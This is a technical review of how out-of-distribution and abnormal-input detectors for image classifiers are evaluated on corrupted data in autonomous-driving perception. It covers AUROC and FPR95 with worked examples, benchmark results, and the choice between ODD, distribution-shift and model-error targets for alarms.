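# Evaluating Out-of-Distribution and Abnormal-Input Detectors on Corrupted Data in Safety-Critical Perception

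## Abnormal-input detection and the standard way of testing it

Abnormal-input detection is the task of detecting, while a system runs, that a neural network has received an input its training did not prepare it for. Most researchers call it out-of-distribution detection, a name that came into use in 2017, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). It is needed because a classifier that sorts road users into cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians returns one of those four labels for any image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a deer, which the network can only mislabel because no deer appears in its training images. The network may well label the deer a car with high confidence.

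The *perception model* is the neural network that turns sensor data into labels, boxes or segmented regions. The *detector* gives each input an abnormality score and raises an alarm when that score reaches a threshold. A network that looks for objects in the scene is an object-detection model, which is a kind of perception model and not a detector in this sense.

### One frame, from camera to fallback

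*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The camera is part of the sense stage, and the perception model is part of the understand stage. A planner then chooses a course, and low-level controllers carry it out. The detector works alongside the perception model as a run-time monitor. It can be part of the same network, which saves computation but makes its performance depend on the model it monitors, or it can be a separate algorithm around the network, which makes its output more independent of that model.

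Suppose a frame shows the deer. For each class the perception model computes a number called a logit, say 6 for car, 1 for truck, 0 for cyclist and 2 for pedestrian (the figures are invented). The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probability for car is about 403/415, or 0.97. The simplest detector, which is still the baseline in most comparisons, uses one minus the highest probability as its score, here 0.03. If the threshold is 0.3, the detector raises no alarm, and the planner receives the label "car" for a deer. Nitsch and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the fast-growing exponential in the formula, which turns a modest lead among the logits into a probability close to 1. Their own detector fits a Gaussian to the logits of each class after training and scores a new image by how far it lies from the Gaussian of the predicted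 class.

Now suppose a frame shows a real car in fog, and the logits are 3, 2, 1 and 1.5. Car is still the top class, with a probability of 0.58. The score is 0.42, which triggers the alarm, so the detector rejects a correct label after accepting a wrong one.

The response to an alarm depends on the vehicle. Yang and colleagues have the system warn the driver and hand over control, while Nitsch and colleagues describe switching to a safe fallback mode. A car might also slow down or temporarily rely on a sensor that fog affects less. Hodge and colleagues point out that designers have to plan for these responses early, because the architecture must route such decisions in real time. According to Nitsch and colleagues, one reason to have a detector is that without it, a car can protect itself only by driving cautiously all the time. A detector that raises an alarm every few seconds would defeat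 this purpose by making the car constantly cautious again.

### What the terms mean on the road

| Term | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (ID) | From the same distribution as the training data; in practice, the ordinary test split | A clear daytime street from the same recordings as the training images |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Not from the training distribution, for whatever reason | The deer, or the car in fog if the training images held no fog |
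| Semantic shift | A change in what the input shows, such as an object class absent from training | The deer |
| Covariate shift | A change in how the input looks while the correct label stays the same | A car at night, for a model that learned from daytime images |
| Corruption | A covariate shift that comes from degrading a clean input, usually with software, at a numbered severity | Synthetic fog over a clear frame, at severity 3 of 5 |
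| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions for which the maker specifies the system | Motorways in daylight without fog |

Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input, stays the same. They list several causes. A hardware fault can blur the camera image, the rain can be heavier than the designers anticipated, the training data may have covered some conditions thinly, or a car designed for American roads may be driven in Britain. Corruptions imitate the first two causes. CIFAR-10-C, a standard corrupted dataset, applies 19 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five severities each, according to *TASTE* (2026).

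"Inside the ODD" and "in-distribution" mean different things, as Hodge and colleagues show with traffic signs. For a car sold in Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, yet the model may never have learned the sign because only a handful of training images contain it. A third sign may have had plenty of training images, but the model still fails on it because of how the engineers set up the training. Hodge and colleagues extend the term OOD to cover this last case too. Under the stricter definition, the frame is normal and the model's prediction is wrong. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat finding wrong predictions on ID data as a separate task, called misclassification detection.

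### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, an evaluator needs inputs labelled normal or abnormal and a measure of how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. Two measures are most common.

The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it out with half credit for ties. With higher scores meaning "more abnormal", their formula becomes:

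AUROC = P(S_abnormal > S_normal) + ½ · P(S_abnormal = S_normal)

Suppose five normal inputs have scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.60, and five abnormal inputs have scores of 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. There are 25 ways to pair a normal input with an abnormal one.

| Abnormal score | Normal scores below it | Ties | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
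| 0.80 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The credits add up to 21.5, so AUROC is 21.5/25 = 0.86. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the top score from 0.90 to 0.99 doesn't change it. AUROC also doesn't use a threshold, but a detector running in a car needs one.

The second measure, FPR95, is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. Catching four of the five abnormal inputs would be only 80%, so the threshold has to catch all five, which puts it at 0.30. Two of the five normal inputs, with scores of 0.35 and 0.60, also reach that threshold, so FPR95 is 40%. The measure is sensitive to the abnormal inputs with the lowest scores. If the lowest abnormal score were 0.12 instead of 0.30, AUROC would fall from 0.86 to 0.78, while FPR95 would double to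 80%.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the most widely used benchmark for image classifiers, treats abnormal inputs as the positives, which gives the definition above. Other papers set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass and report the share of abnormal inputs that also pass. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, declares OOD samples the positive class but measures the error rate at the point where 95% of ID data passes. In the toy set, keeping all five normal inputs pushes the threshold above 0.60, and three of the five abnormal inputs pass, so the same detector now has an "FPR95" of 60%. The difference matters to a safety engineer because the first definition measures nuisance alarms at a fixed catch rate, while the second measures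 misses at a fixed nuisance rate. AUROC is the same under both.

### The clean benchmark

The usual test needs no damaged images at all. In the OpenOOD version, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it goes like this:

1. Train the perception model on one labelled dataset. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 training images.
2. Take that dataset's test split as the normal inputs. Zhang and colleagues use 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and keep the other 1,000 for tuning.
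3. Take a dataset with other classes as the abnormal inputs. A common choice is SVHN, which consists of photographed house-number digits; the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 against SVHN among the standard pairs.
4. Remove abnormal images that show a known class after all. Zhang and colleagues took 1,305 such images out of the scenery dataset Places365.
5. Score every image with the detector and report AUROC, usually with FPR95 beside it.

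Zhang and colleagues tune detectors on a separate set of abnormal images, from classes that do not appear in the final test. Earlier papers often tuned on the test images themselves. Zhang and colleagues also split the abnormal datasets into near-OOD datasets, which resemble the normal data, and far-OOD datasets, which look quite different. When CIFAR-10 is the normal data, for example, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because it comes from the same source and shows everyday objects of other classes, while SVHN is far-OOD.

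Nitsch and colleagues ran a driving version of the test. Their normal inputs were road users cropped from KITTI and nuScenes, two datasets recorded from vehicles, and their abnormal inputs were the test images of ImageNet, a large general photo collection. They skipped the fourth step and left in ImageNet's pictures of cars because they considered the overlap small and the same for every method. The test therefore counted it as an error when a detector accepted one of these pictures, even though "car" was the correct label.

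Scores on the clean benchmark are now very high. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built InterNeg, a detector based on CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. InterNeg compares an image with the names of the known classes and with a large stock of other words, and treats it as abnormal if it fits the other words better. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the abnormal data, it reaches an AUROC of 99.97%. When the threshold is set to keep 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepts 0.06% of the SVHN house numbers as normal (the second version of FPR95). Against CIFAR-100, its AUROC is 91.81% and it accepts 37.26% of the abnormal images. *AOE* (2026) instead trains the classifier with extra outlier images, and its average on the near group is slightly better than InterNeg's.

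| AUROC in %, averaged over each group | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability, the 2017 baseline (Zhang and colleagues) | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Training with outliers (*AOE*) | 95.64 | 97.04 | – | – |
| InterNeg (Xu and colleagues) | 95.13 | 99.29 | 82.20 | 96.71 |

These rows describe different set-ups. The baseline uses the output of the classifier it is supposed to guard. InterNeg uses a much larger network trained on far broader data, quite possibly including house numbers, so "abnormal" means little more than "not on the list of classes". It also stores information from test images that look clearly abnormal and uses it to classify later ones. A car on a motorway would seldom have a supply of such images.

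A detector that scores well on one benchmark may score poorly on another. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a detector called ASH, which prunes and rescales the network's internal activations, ranked first among the add-on methods on ImageNet-1K, with 78.17% on the near group. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.27%, nearly 13 points below the plain softmax baseline.

Some detectors use abnormal images to fit their scoring rule. The usual check fits the rule on one half of an abnormal dataset and tests it on the other half. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) instead left out a whole dataset, fitted the rule on the remaining ones and tested it on the one left out. For a linear rule on the network's features, AUROC fell from 98.91% to 91.65% on ImageNet and from 94.51% to 74.70% on CIFAR-100, where a reference score that needs no fitting reached 80.84%. The rule had mostly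 learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set did no such harm, so the objection does not apply to routine tuning. The abnormal data in this study were unknown classes, but a detector fitted to one type of synthetic fog seems vulnerable to the same failure.

### Why unknown classes are the easy case

House numbers are easy to tell apart from photographs of birds and trucks partly because they differ in both content and low-level statistics (the texture, colour and contrast of the pixels), and a detector can succeed using either difference. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) quantified the distance by measuring how sharply a trained network's loss curves when its weights change slightly. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature was 6.1 times as high on near-OOD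 images as on normal ones, and 16.9 times as high on far-OOD images.

Corrupting an image doesn't change the class of the object in it, so a detector can't use an unfamiliar class, such as an animal in a dataset of trucks, to identify corrupted images. *Position* (2026), a paper on uncertainty estimates, tested deep ensembles on a mixture of clean CIFAR-10 images and copies with added noise. A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty score. The scores were very similar for clean and noisy images, and the separation stayed weak even as the noise became more severe.

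When an object belongs to no known class, the perception model cannot label it correctly, because the correct label is not among its outputs. Every correct alarm therefore also catches an error, and counting abnormal inputs caught gives the same result as counting errors caught. When an object from a known class appears in corrupted data, the correct label is still available and the model may well produce it, so a correct alarm does not necessarily catch an error.

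A perception model might be right on all of 100 clear frames but only 70 of 100 foggy ones. Detector A scores every foggy frame above every clear one, so its AUROC for telling fog from no fog is 1.0. But if it flags all the fog, 70 of its 100 alarms discard a correct output. Detector B gives high scores only to the 30 foggy frames the model gets wrong, and scores the other 70 like clear ones. Its AUROC is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is poor by the standards of the table above, yet it catches every error and rejects no correct output. If the abnormal frames contain deer instead of fog, the model is wrong on all 100, so B must flag every one of them, as A does.

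B is still not the better detector in every case. If the ODD excludes fog, the car should not be driving in it, no matter how many labels are correct, so the specification requires A's alarms.

Published benchmarks differ on whether corrupted images of known classes should count as normal. Zhang and colleagues count them as normal in their full-spectrum test, since people would still call a blurry dog a dog. They also add images in unusual styles and a re-collected ImageNet test set to the normal set. On this larger set, the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier drops from 76.18% to 54.35%. The softmax baseline's near-group AUROC drops from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lose more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that detectors confuse a changed appearance with a new class. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026)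 argues for the opposite labelling when a covariate shift leaves an image that no model should have to interpret, because the system should then discard the prediction.

An evaluator who moves from house numbers to fog must therefore first decide whether an alarm is correct on any foggy frame, on any frame outside the ODD, or only on a frame where the perception model errs. The evaluator then works out how corruption affects the kind of detector under test, because a score based on softmax probabilities and a score based on distances can react differently to the same blur. The next step is to build the corrupted test set, often modeled on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption types at five severities to clean photographs. Because software fog only approximates real fog, the evaluator also has to check it against real fog and consider what it can reveal about conditions that nobody listed.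 The evaluator can then compare the detector's scores with the perception model's actual errors. After that, the evaluator fixes a threshold and counts alarms over whole drives, where a correct warning can still come too late, a concern that also bears on the US federal investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings. Finally, the evaluator decides which claims in a safety argument the results can support.

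## Deciding what counts as a correct alarm

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three common rules for deciding which test inputs a detector should flag. The third rule comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022).

| Target | An alarm on input x is correct if | What the evaluator needs in order to label x |
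|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | x comes from conditions that the specification excludes | A written ODD and a record of the conditions |
| Out-of-distribution | x ∉ D_ID | A decision about where D_ID ends |
| Out-of-model-scope (model error) | f(x) ≠ Ω(x) | The correct answer and the model's output |

D_ID is the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data, f(x) is the perception model's output, and Ω(x) is the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model as the set of inputs it gets right:

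D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Retraining a model changes which inputs it gets wrong, so the evaluator has to recompute the model-error labels each time. For an object-detection model, the evaluator also has to define what counts as an error, such as by setting how much a predicted box must overlap the true one.

The image alone is often not enough to apply the ODD rule. Monitors that check the ODD usually also read other sensors, for example to get the vehicle's position, and compare the readings with fixed limits. Dario and colleagues place the training distribution inside the ODD because the maker is supposed to collect data that represent the ODD, but about 36% of the original training images in their own runway-detection experiment fell outside it. They reserve "OOD" for inputs that are inside the ODD but outside the training distribution, so the same frame can't count as both OOD and outside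 the ODD.

The two papers have three authors in common but use these categories differently. In the 2022 paper, OOD and out-of-model-scope are two ways to evaluate detectors, and the same detector can be evaluated both ways. Dario and colleagues also classify detectors by their inputs. A monitor that uses only the image is an OOD monitor, while one that uses the perception model's internal features or outputs is an out-of-model-scope monitor, since an unusual feature may come from an unusual image or from a model error on an ordinary one. By that standard, most published "OOD detectors", including the softmax baseline, are error detectors. This classification helps engineers plan an architecture, but in a test, a frame's label can't depend on which detector is being tested, because then no two detectors could be compared.

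OOD status and model error disagree in two of the four possible combinations:

| | Perception model is right | Perception model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Clear frame, car labelled "car": an alarm is false under both rules | Clear frame, cyclist labelled "pedestrian": an alarm is correct only under the model-error rule |
| Out-of-distribution | Foggy frame, car labelled "car": an alarm is correct only under the OOD rule | Foggy frame, car labelled "truck": an alarm is correct under both rules |

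With deer in place of fog, the only disagreement left is over errors on ordinary frames.

### Brightness as a worked example

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4 and ran an ordinary classifier on them. Its accuracy fell from 0.937 on the original images to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379, respectively.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 original images and the same 10,000 images brightened by one factor, and a detector flags all the brightened images and none of the originals. Under the OOD rule, the detector has a perfect score. Under the model-error rule, its precision is the share of its alarms that fall on errors, and its recall is the share of all errors that it flags. The detector misses all 630 errors that the classifier makes on the originals.

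| Brightness factor | Errors among the 10,000 brightened images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,960 | 0.196 | 1,960 / 2,590 = 0.757 |
| 3 | 4,480 | 0.448 | 4,480 / 5,110 = 0.877 |
| 4 | 6,210 | 0.621 | 6,210 / 6,840 = 0.908 |

At factor 2, the detector discards 10,000 outputs, 80.4% of them correct, and still accepts the 6.3% of original images that the classifier gets wrong. Recall also depends on how common bright images are. With only 1,000 bright images at factor 2 alongside the 10,000 originals, the detector catches 196 of 826 errors, a recall of 0.24, even though the detector and classifier are unchanged.

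It is also unclear where "out-of-distribution" begins in this example. Factor 2 lowers the classifier's accuracy by 13 points, and Guérin and colleagues see no principled reason to call those images either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. They cite a result that in high-dimensional spaces such as images, even ordinary test data lie outside the region spanned by the training examples, so strictly speaking only the training images are certain to be in-distribution. Human labels don't settle the question either, because a network doesn't necessarily struggle with the same images as a person.

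One alternative is to call a *set* of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen floor. With a floor of 80%, factor 2 just passes and factor 3 fails. This rule is unambiguous once someone has chosen the floor, and it suits corruptions because they come in sets of one type and severity. But it doesn't classify individual images, and it depends on the model.

### An ideal detector, judged by model errors

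To see how much this matters on standard data, Guérin and colleagues built 54 test scenarios by pairing each of three normal datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers) with nine abnormal sets and using two network architectures. Three of the nine sets held new classes, three covariate shifts (brightness at factor 3, blur and pixelation), and three adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. The team then simulated an ideal OOD detector by reading off the known labels, and scored it against the classifier's errors.

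On new classes, a perfect out-of-distribution detector always had a precision of 1, because the classifier can't be right about a class it doesn't have. Its median recall was still below 0.93, so in most of those runs it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on ordinary test images. For example, with 630 errors on 10,000 normal images and 10,000 images of new classes, recall is 10,000 / 10,630, or 0.94, and a less accurate classifier lowers it further. Recall was worse for the covariate shifts and the attacks, and precision also dropped considerably.

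The choice of target also changed the rankings of real detectors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors in pairs across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags whatever falls outside them, clearly had the highest recall for model errors, but it did not stand out when the abnormal sets were the target. The other five detectors need a threshold, and the study gave each one the threshold that produced its best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall). Nobody could choose thresholds that well in operation, so the comparison is about the quality of the scores the detectors produce.

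The choice of target also affects how to train the detector. One of the classifiers misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images. Under the OOD rule these images count as normal, but it makes little sense to teach a detector meant to catch errors that they are safe. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified training images, the mean recall of Outside-the-Box rose slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision fell by a statistically detectable amount, but too little to change its rounded value of 0.68.

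Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should drop the OOD target and always score detectors by model errors. Their experiments establish that the OOD target is a poor substitute when the evaluator cares about errors, but they don't settle whether evaluators should always care about errors.

### Do detectors react to content or to appearance?

On the clean benchmark, abnormal images usually differ from normal ones in both content and appearance. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two by collecting images with new content but much the same appearance. They took 31,807 images of 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual thousand ImageNet classes come. They removed every class that is a broader or narrower term for a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which is broader than the known class "ice cream", and then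 spent 26 hours sorting the rest by hand.

They tested nine detectors on 13 classifiers with this dataset. The table shows six of the detectors. Two use only the classifier's largest output, one as a probability and the other as a raw logit. The energy score combines all the logits. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, and ViM combines features with logits.

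| AUROC in %, mean of 13 classifiers | New classes against clean known classes | New classes against corrupted known classes | Model errors against correct outputs, on the same images as the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 80.8 |
| Largest logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 76.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 43.6 | 57.1 |
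| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 51.9 |

A value below 50% in the middle column means that a corrupted picture of a known object tends to look *more* abnormal to the detector than a clean picture of an unknown one. The last two columns use identical images and identical scores. Only the labelling rule differs, and it moves the softmax baseline from 55.5% to 80.8%. (New classes count as errors here, which makes up part of that figure.)

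The baseline is also the best detector of errors in every comparison that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran. On clean images, the largest-logit score is slightly better than the baseline at finding new classes (80.5% to 79.8%) but worse at finding errors (84.1% to 86.9%). They explain that the largest-logit score ranks the new classes no differently from the baseline but gives more normal-looking scores to known-class images that the classifier gets wrong. This improves the new-class figure, but a safety monitor needs to give those images more abnormal scores.

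Two further checks support the same conclusion. In the first, which used a single photo, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on an ostrich that the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, all the detectors they tried ranked the photo as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. Afterwards, the baseline ranked it as more normal than 95.3% of them, but ViM's figure fell to 61.6%. The second check used networks with random weights, for which no input is in-distribution because they have not been trained. Detectors attached to these networks still flagged severely blurred images as abnormal and ranked severely noisy images as more normal than clean ones, but they detected new classes at a rate near chance. Part of a detector's AUROC on blur may therefore be unrelated to what the perception model has learned. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network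 is an easy way to check.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They compare the question "is this image OOD?" to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say how many grains can be removed before a heap of sand stops being a heap. They graded the images of ImageNet-21K on two eight-level scales, one for the shift in content and one for the shift in appearance, instead of dividing them into OOD and not OOD. They used features from CLIP, the image-and-caption network, and learned a rotation that puts content in one half of the feature vector and appearance in the other. An image's two levels come from its distance to its close neighbours in the training data, measured separately in each half.

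On these photographs, content had the largest effect on detection. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest content level to the highest. For the softmax baseline, AUROC rose by an average of 5.6 points per level of content and fell by an average of 2.0 points per level of appearance, so new content was harder to detect when its appearance was also more unusual.

The results differed on a second set of images, which Long and colleagues generated in 51 styles, from film noir to papercut. In this set, a stranger appearance usually made an image easier to flag, and for the Mahalanobis score, appearance had about as much effect as content (2.9 points per level against 2.7).

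The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Long and colleagues treat every graded image as abnormal and ask what makes it easier to detect, and their photographs vary only mildly in style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky count strongly altered pictures of known objects as normal and ask whether the detector flags them. Their set-up is closer to that of an evaluator with a corrupted test set. Long and colleagues' generated images suggest that the results differ because the detector seems to treat a change in appearance as abnormal only once the change is large. Neither study graded fog or lens damage, so evaluators still need to measure how large a change triggers an alarm for a given camera.

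### The demand to accept corrupted objects

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat a detector's sensitivity to appearance as a defect. They argue that the aim of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, so a detector that rejects a familiar object for looking different works against the model it is meant to protect. Their paper introduced the full-spectrum rule that Zhang and colleagues later adopted, which counts altered images of known classes as normal.

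Scores fall sharply under this rule. With handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as the normal data and pictures of letters and clothes as the near group of abnormal data, the energy score reached a mean AUROC of 99.49%. It fell to 31.56% when the normal data also included digits from two other sources, so the unfamiliar-looking digits now seemed more abnormal than the clothes. Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried a score that ignores content almost entirely, using only the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer activations, which reflect properties like contrast and texture. This score reached 99.78% on the original digits test, higher than any of the established detectors, so a detector could have solved that benchmark without recognising digits.

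Their own detector subtracts this appearance score from one that covers everything:

score(x) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

Here x stands for the image's high-level features and x_n for the first-layer statistics. A low score means the image is abnormal. Under the full-spectrum rule, the score raised the digits figure to 88.47%. On the original test it did worse than the energy score, at 93.85%. A detector designed to cancel out appearance is unsuitable for detecting fog.

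Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same requirement to 19 corruptions at all five severities. They subtract the AUROC on the original test from the AUROC after adding corrupted normal images, so a detector unaffected by the corruptions scores zero. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector using features from a mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-B/16) fell from 94.91% to 84.64%, a score of −10.27. Rescaling each feature vector to length one raised the AUROC with corrupted images to 94.99%, so some of the sensitivity came from the lengths of the vectors.

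The demand is reasonable for mild corruption, where the model still works and an alarm would only waste a good output, but it is much harder to defend at every severity. The full-spectrum version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes 10,000 ImageNet-C images from all five severities, all labelled normal. If the classifier gets one of these images wrong, a detector meant to catch model errors should flag it, but the benchmark would count that alarm as false. Khazaie and colleagues also count pictures turned by 90 degrees as normal, because a cat on its side is still a cat. But if the view from a car's front camera suddenly turns by 90 degrees, something has gone badly wrong, and the detector should raise an alarm even if the object labels are unchanged.

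### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further than the critics of benchmarks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that no better scoring formula will fix detectors, because the scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A softmax-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which *known* label to assign, and a feature-based score measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training images. Both can be high for a normal input or low for an abnormal one, since training only on known classes does not require a classifier to learn what separates them from everything else.

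A detector can miss a new class or raise an alarm on a normal input. One network, trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, gave dogs almost the same features as cats because nothing in its training required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, where chance is 0.5. False alarms can arise because many ordinary ImageNet photos contain objects of several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which one to name. Uncertainty scores separated these normal photos from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

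Modelling the normal data directly, without a classifier, has a similar flaw, which Li and colleagues illustrate in one dimension. In their example, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and abnormal inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. Simply flagging large values, with no model of the normal data, gives 0.921. The perfect model scores lower because it also flags very negative values, which are rare among normal inputs but even rarer among abnormal ones. The best ranking of inputs depends on the ratio of the two densities, p(x | abnormal) / p(x), which the normal data alone do not determine.

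The examples are convincing for new classes, but it is less clear how far they carry over to corruption. Li and colleagues estimate the unavoidable part of the error by training a linear classifier to separate normal from abnormal images using the network's last-layer features. Even with a very large network, this left more than 5% error on the hard new-class dataset. But this limit applies only to linear rules on last-layer features. Blur and noise change the low-level statistics of an image, and in the digits experiment above, first-layer statistics alone separated datasets almost perfectly. The network may well contain information about corruption even when it lacks information about new classes.

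The verdict also depends on what the evaluator wants to detect. If the goal is to catch model errors, the model's uncertainty about which known label applies is quite close to the right thing to measure. An alarm on the photo with several objects counts against an uncertainty score under the OOD rule, but the classifier may easily give that photo a label other than the official one. This is consistent with the *ImageNet-OOD* comparison, in which the softmax baseline is the best error detector.

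Li and colleagues' argument is strongest against using the model's output to flag corruption itself. Engineers design networks and training methods so that a blurry car and a sharp one get the same output, and the better this works, the harder it is to detect the blur from the output. Training a model to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs can also reduce its accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about a broad set of unfamiliar images, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

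They prefer to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, for instance by adding an "anything else" class. They found that this works only when the examples in that class resemble the inputs that appear later. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. The approach is more practical for corruptions than for unknown objects because software can generate any number of foggy images for such a class, but it offers no guarantee for a condition that nobody thought to simulate.

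### The case for flagging corruption itself

Guérin and colleagues point out that the model-error rule is easy to apply because the evaluator can run the model on labelled datasets. Software corruptions make it easier still, since the corrupted copy keeps the clean image's label. At high severity, though, it becomes doubtful that the label still applies, and they question whether one heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog.

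The greater difficulty is with conditions that are not in any dataset. Determining the model's scope there would require both the correct answer and the model's output for inputs that nobody has recorded, which is why Dario and colleagues call the definition "purely theoretical". A low error rate on 15 synthetic corruptions is weak evidence of how the model will perform on a sixteenth. An engineer can, however, judge from the image whether a frame is degraded without knowing what the perception model will output.

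The classifier may also be right by luck. At brightness factor 4 it gets 37.9% of the images right, while guessing among ten classes would get 10%. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that it recognises a share c of the images and guesses evenly on the rest. Then c + 0.1 × (1 − c) = 0.379, which gives c = 0.31. About 7% of all the images, or nearly a fifth of the correct outputs, would be lucky guesses. Under the model-error rule, an alarm on any of these counts as false. A safety engineer would probably want the alarm, because the classifier is unlikely to guess correctly again on the next frame from the same camera.

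A corruption alarm can also point to a remedy. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that risks and suitable interventions differ even between shifts of the same broad type. Noise may call for filtering and a dirty lens for cleaning, but an alarm that signals only that the model is probably wrong suggests neither remedy.

Slight haze is also corruption, and a detector that flags it will constantly raise needless alarms. Anyone who chooses this target therefore has to set the severity at which an alarm becomes correct. If the ODD specifies a limit, such as a minimum visibility, they can use that, but they have to convert metres of visibility into a severity level such as 3 or 4. Otherwise, they can use the accuracy floor from the brightness example, though this again ties the label to one model.

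### Which target suits which use

| Use | Suitable target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the vehicle within its specified conditions | Outside the ODD | The limit holds even if the model happens to work beyond it, and engineers can verify fixed rules |
| Noticing a failing camera or a condition that nobody listed | Corruption above a stated severity | The label does not require knowing the model's output |
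| Stopping wrong outputs of one particular model | Model error | It measures the harm directly, and also covers errors on clear frames |
| Collecting pictures of new kinds of object for retraining | New classes only, with mildly corrupted known objects as normal | Foggy pictures of cars would fill the collection with objects the model already knows |

A vehicle may need several of these at once, so Dario and colleagues connect an ODD monitor, an OOD monitor and an error monitor in series. The evaluator can prepare by recording separately for each test frame whether the conditions are inside the ODD, which corruption it has and how severe it is, whether it shows an unknown object, and whether the current model is right. Only the last entry changes when the model changes. The evaluator should also choose the main target before looking at any scores, since a detector that fails under one rule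 may score very well under another.

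## What corruption does to each kind of detector

How much fog changes a detector's score depends largely on what the detector measures. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) sorts detectors into four groups by whether they use the classifier's predictions, distances between features, density (how probable an input is under a model of the training data), or reconstruction. Evaluating detectors on corrupted data requires two more groups: simple image statistics, and networks trained specifically to recognise degraded images.

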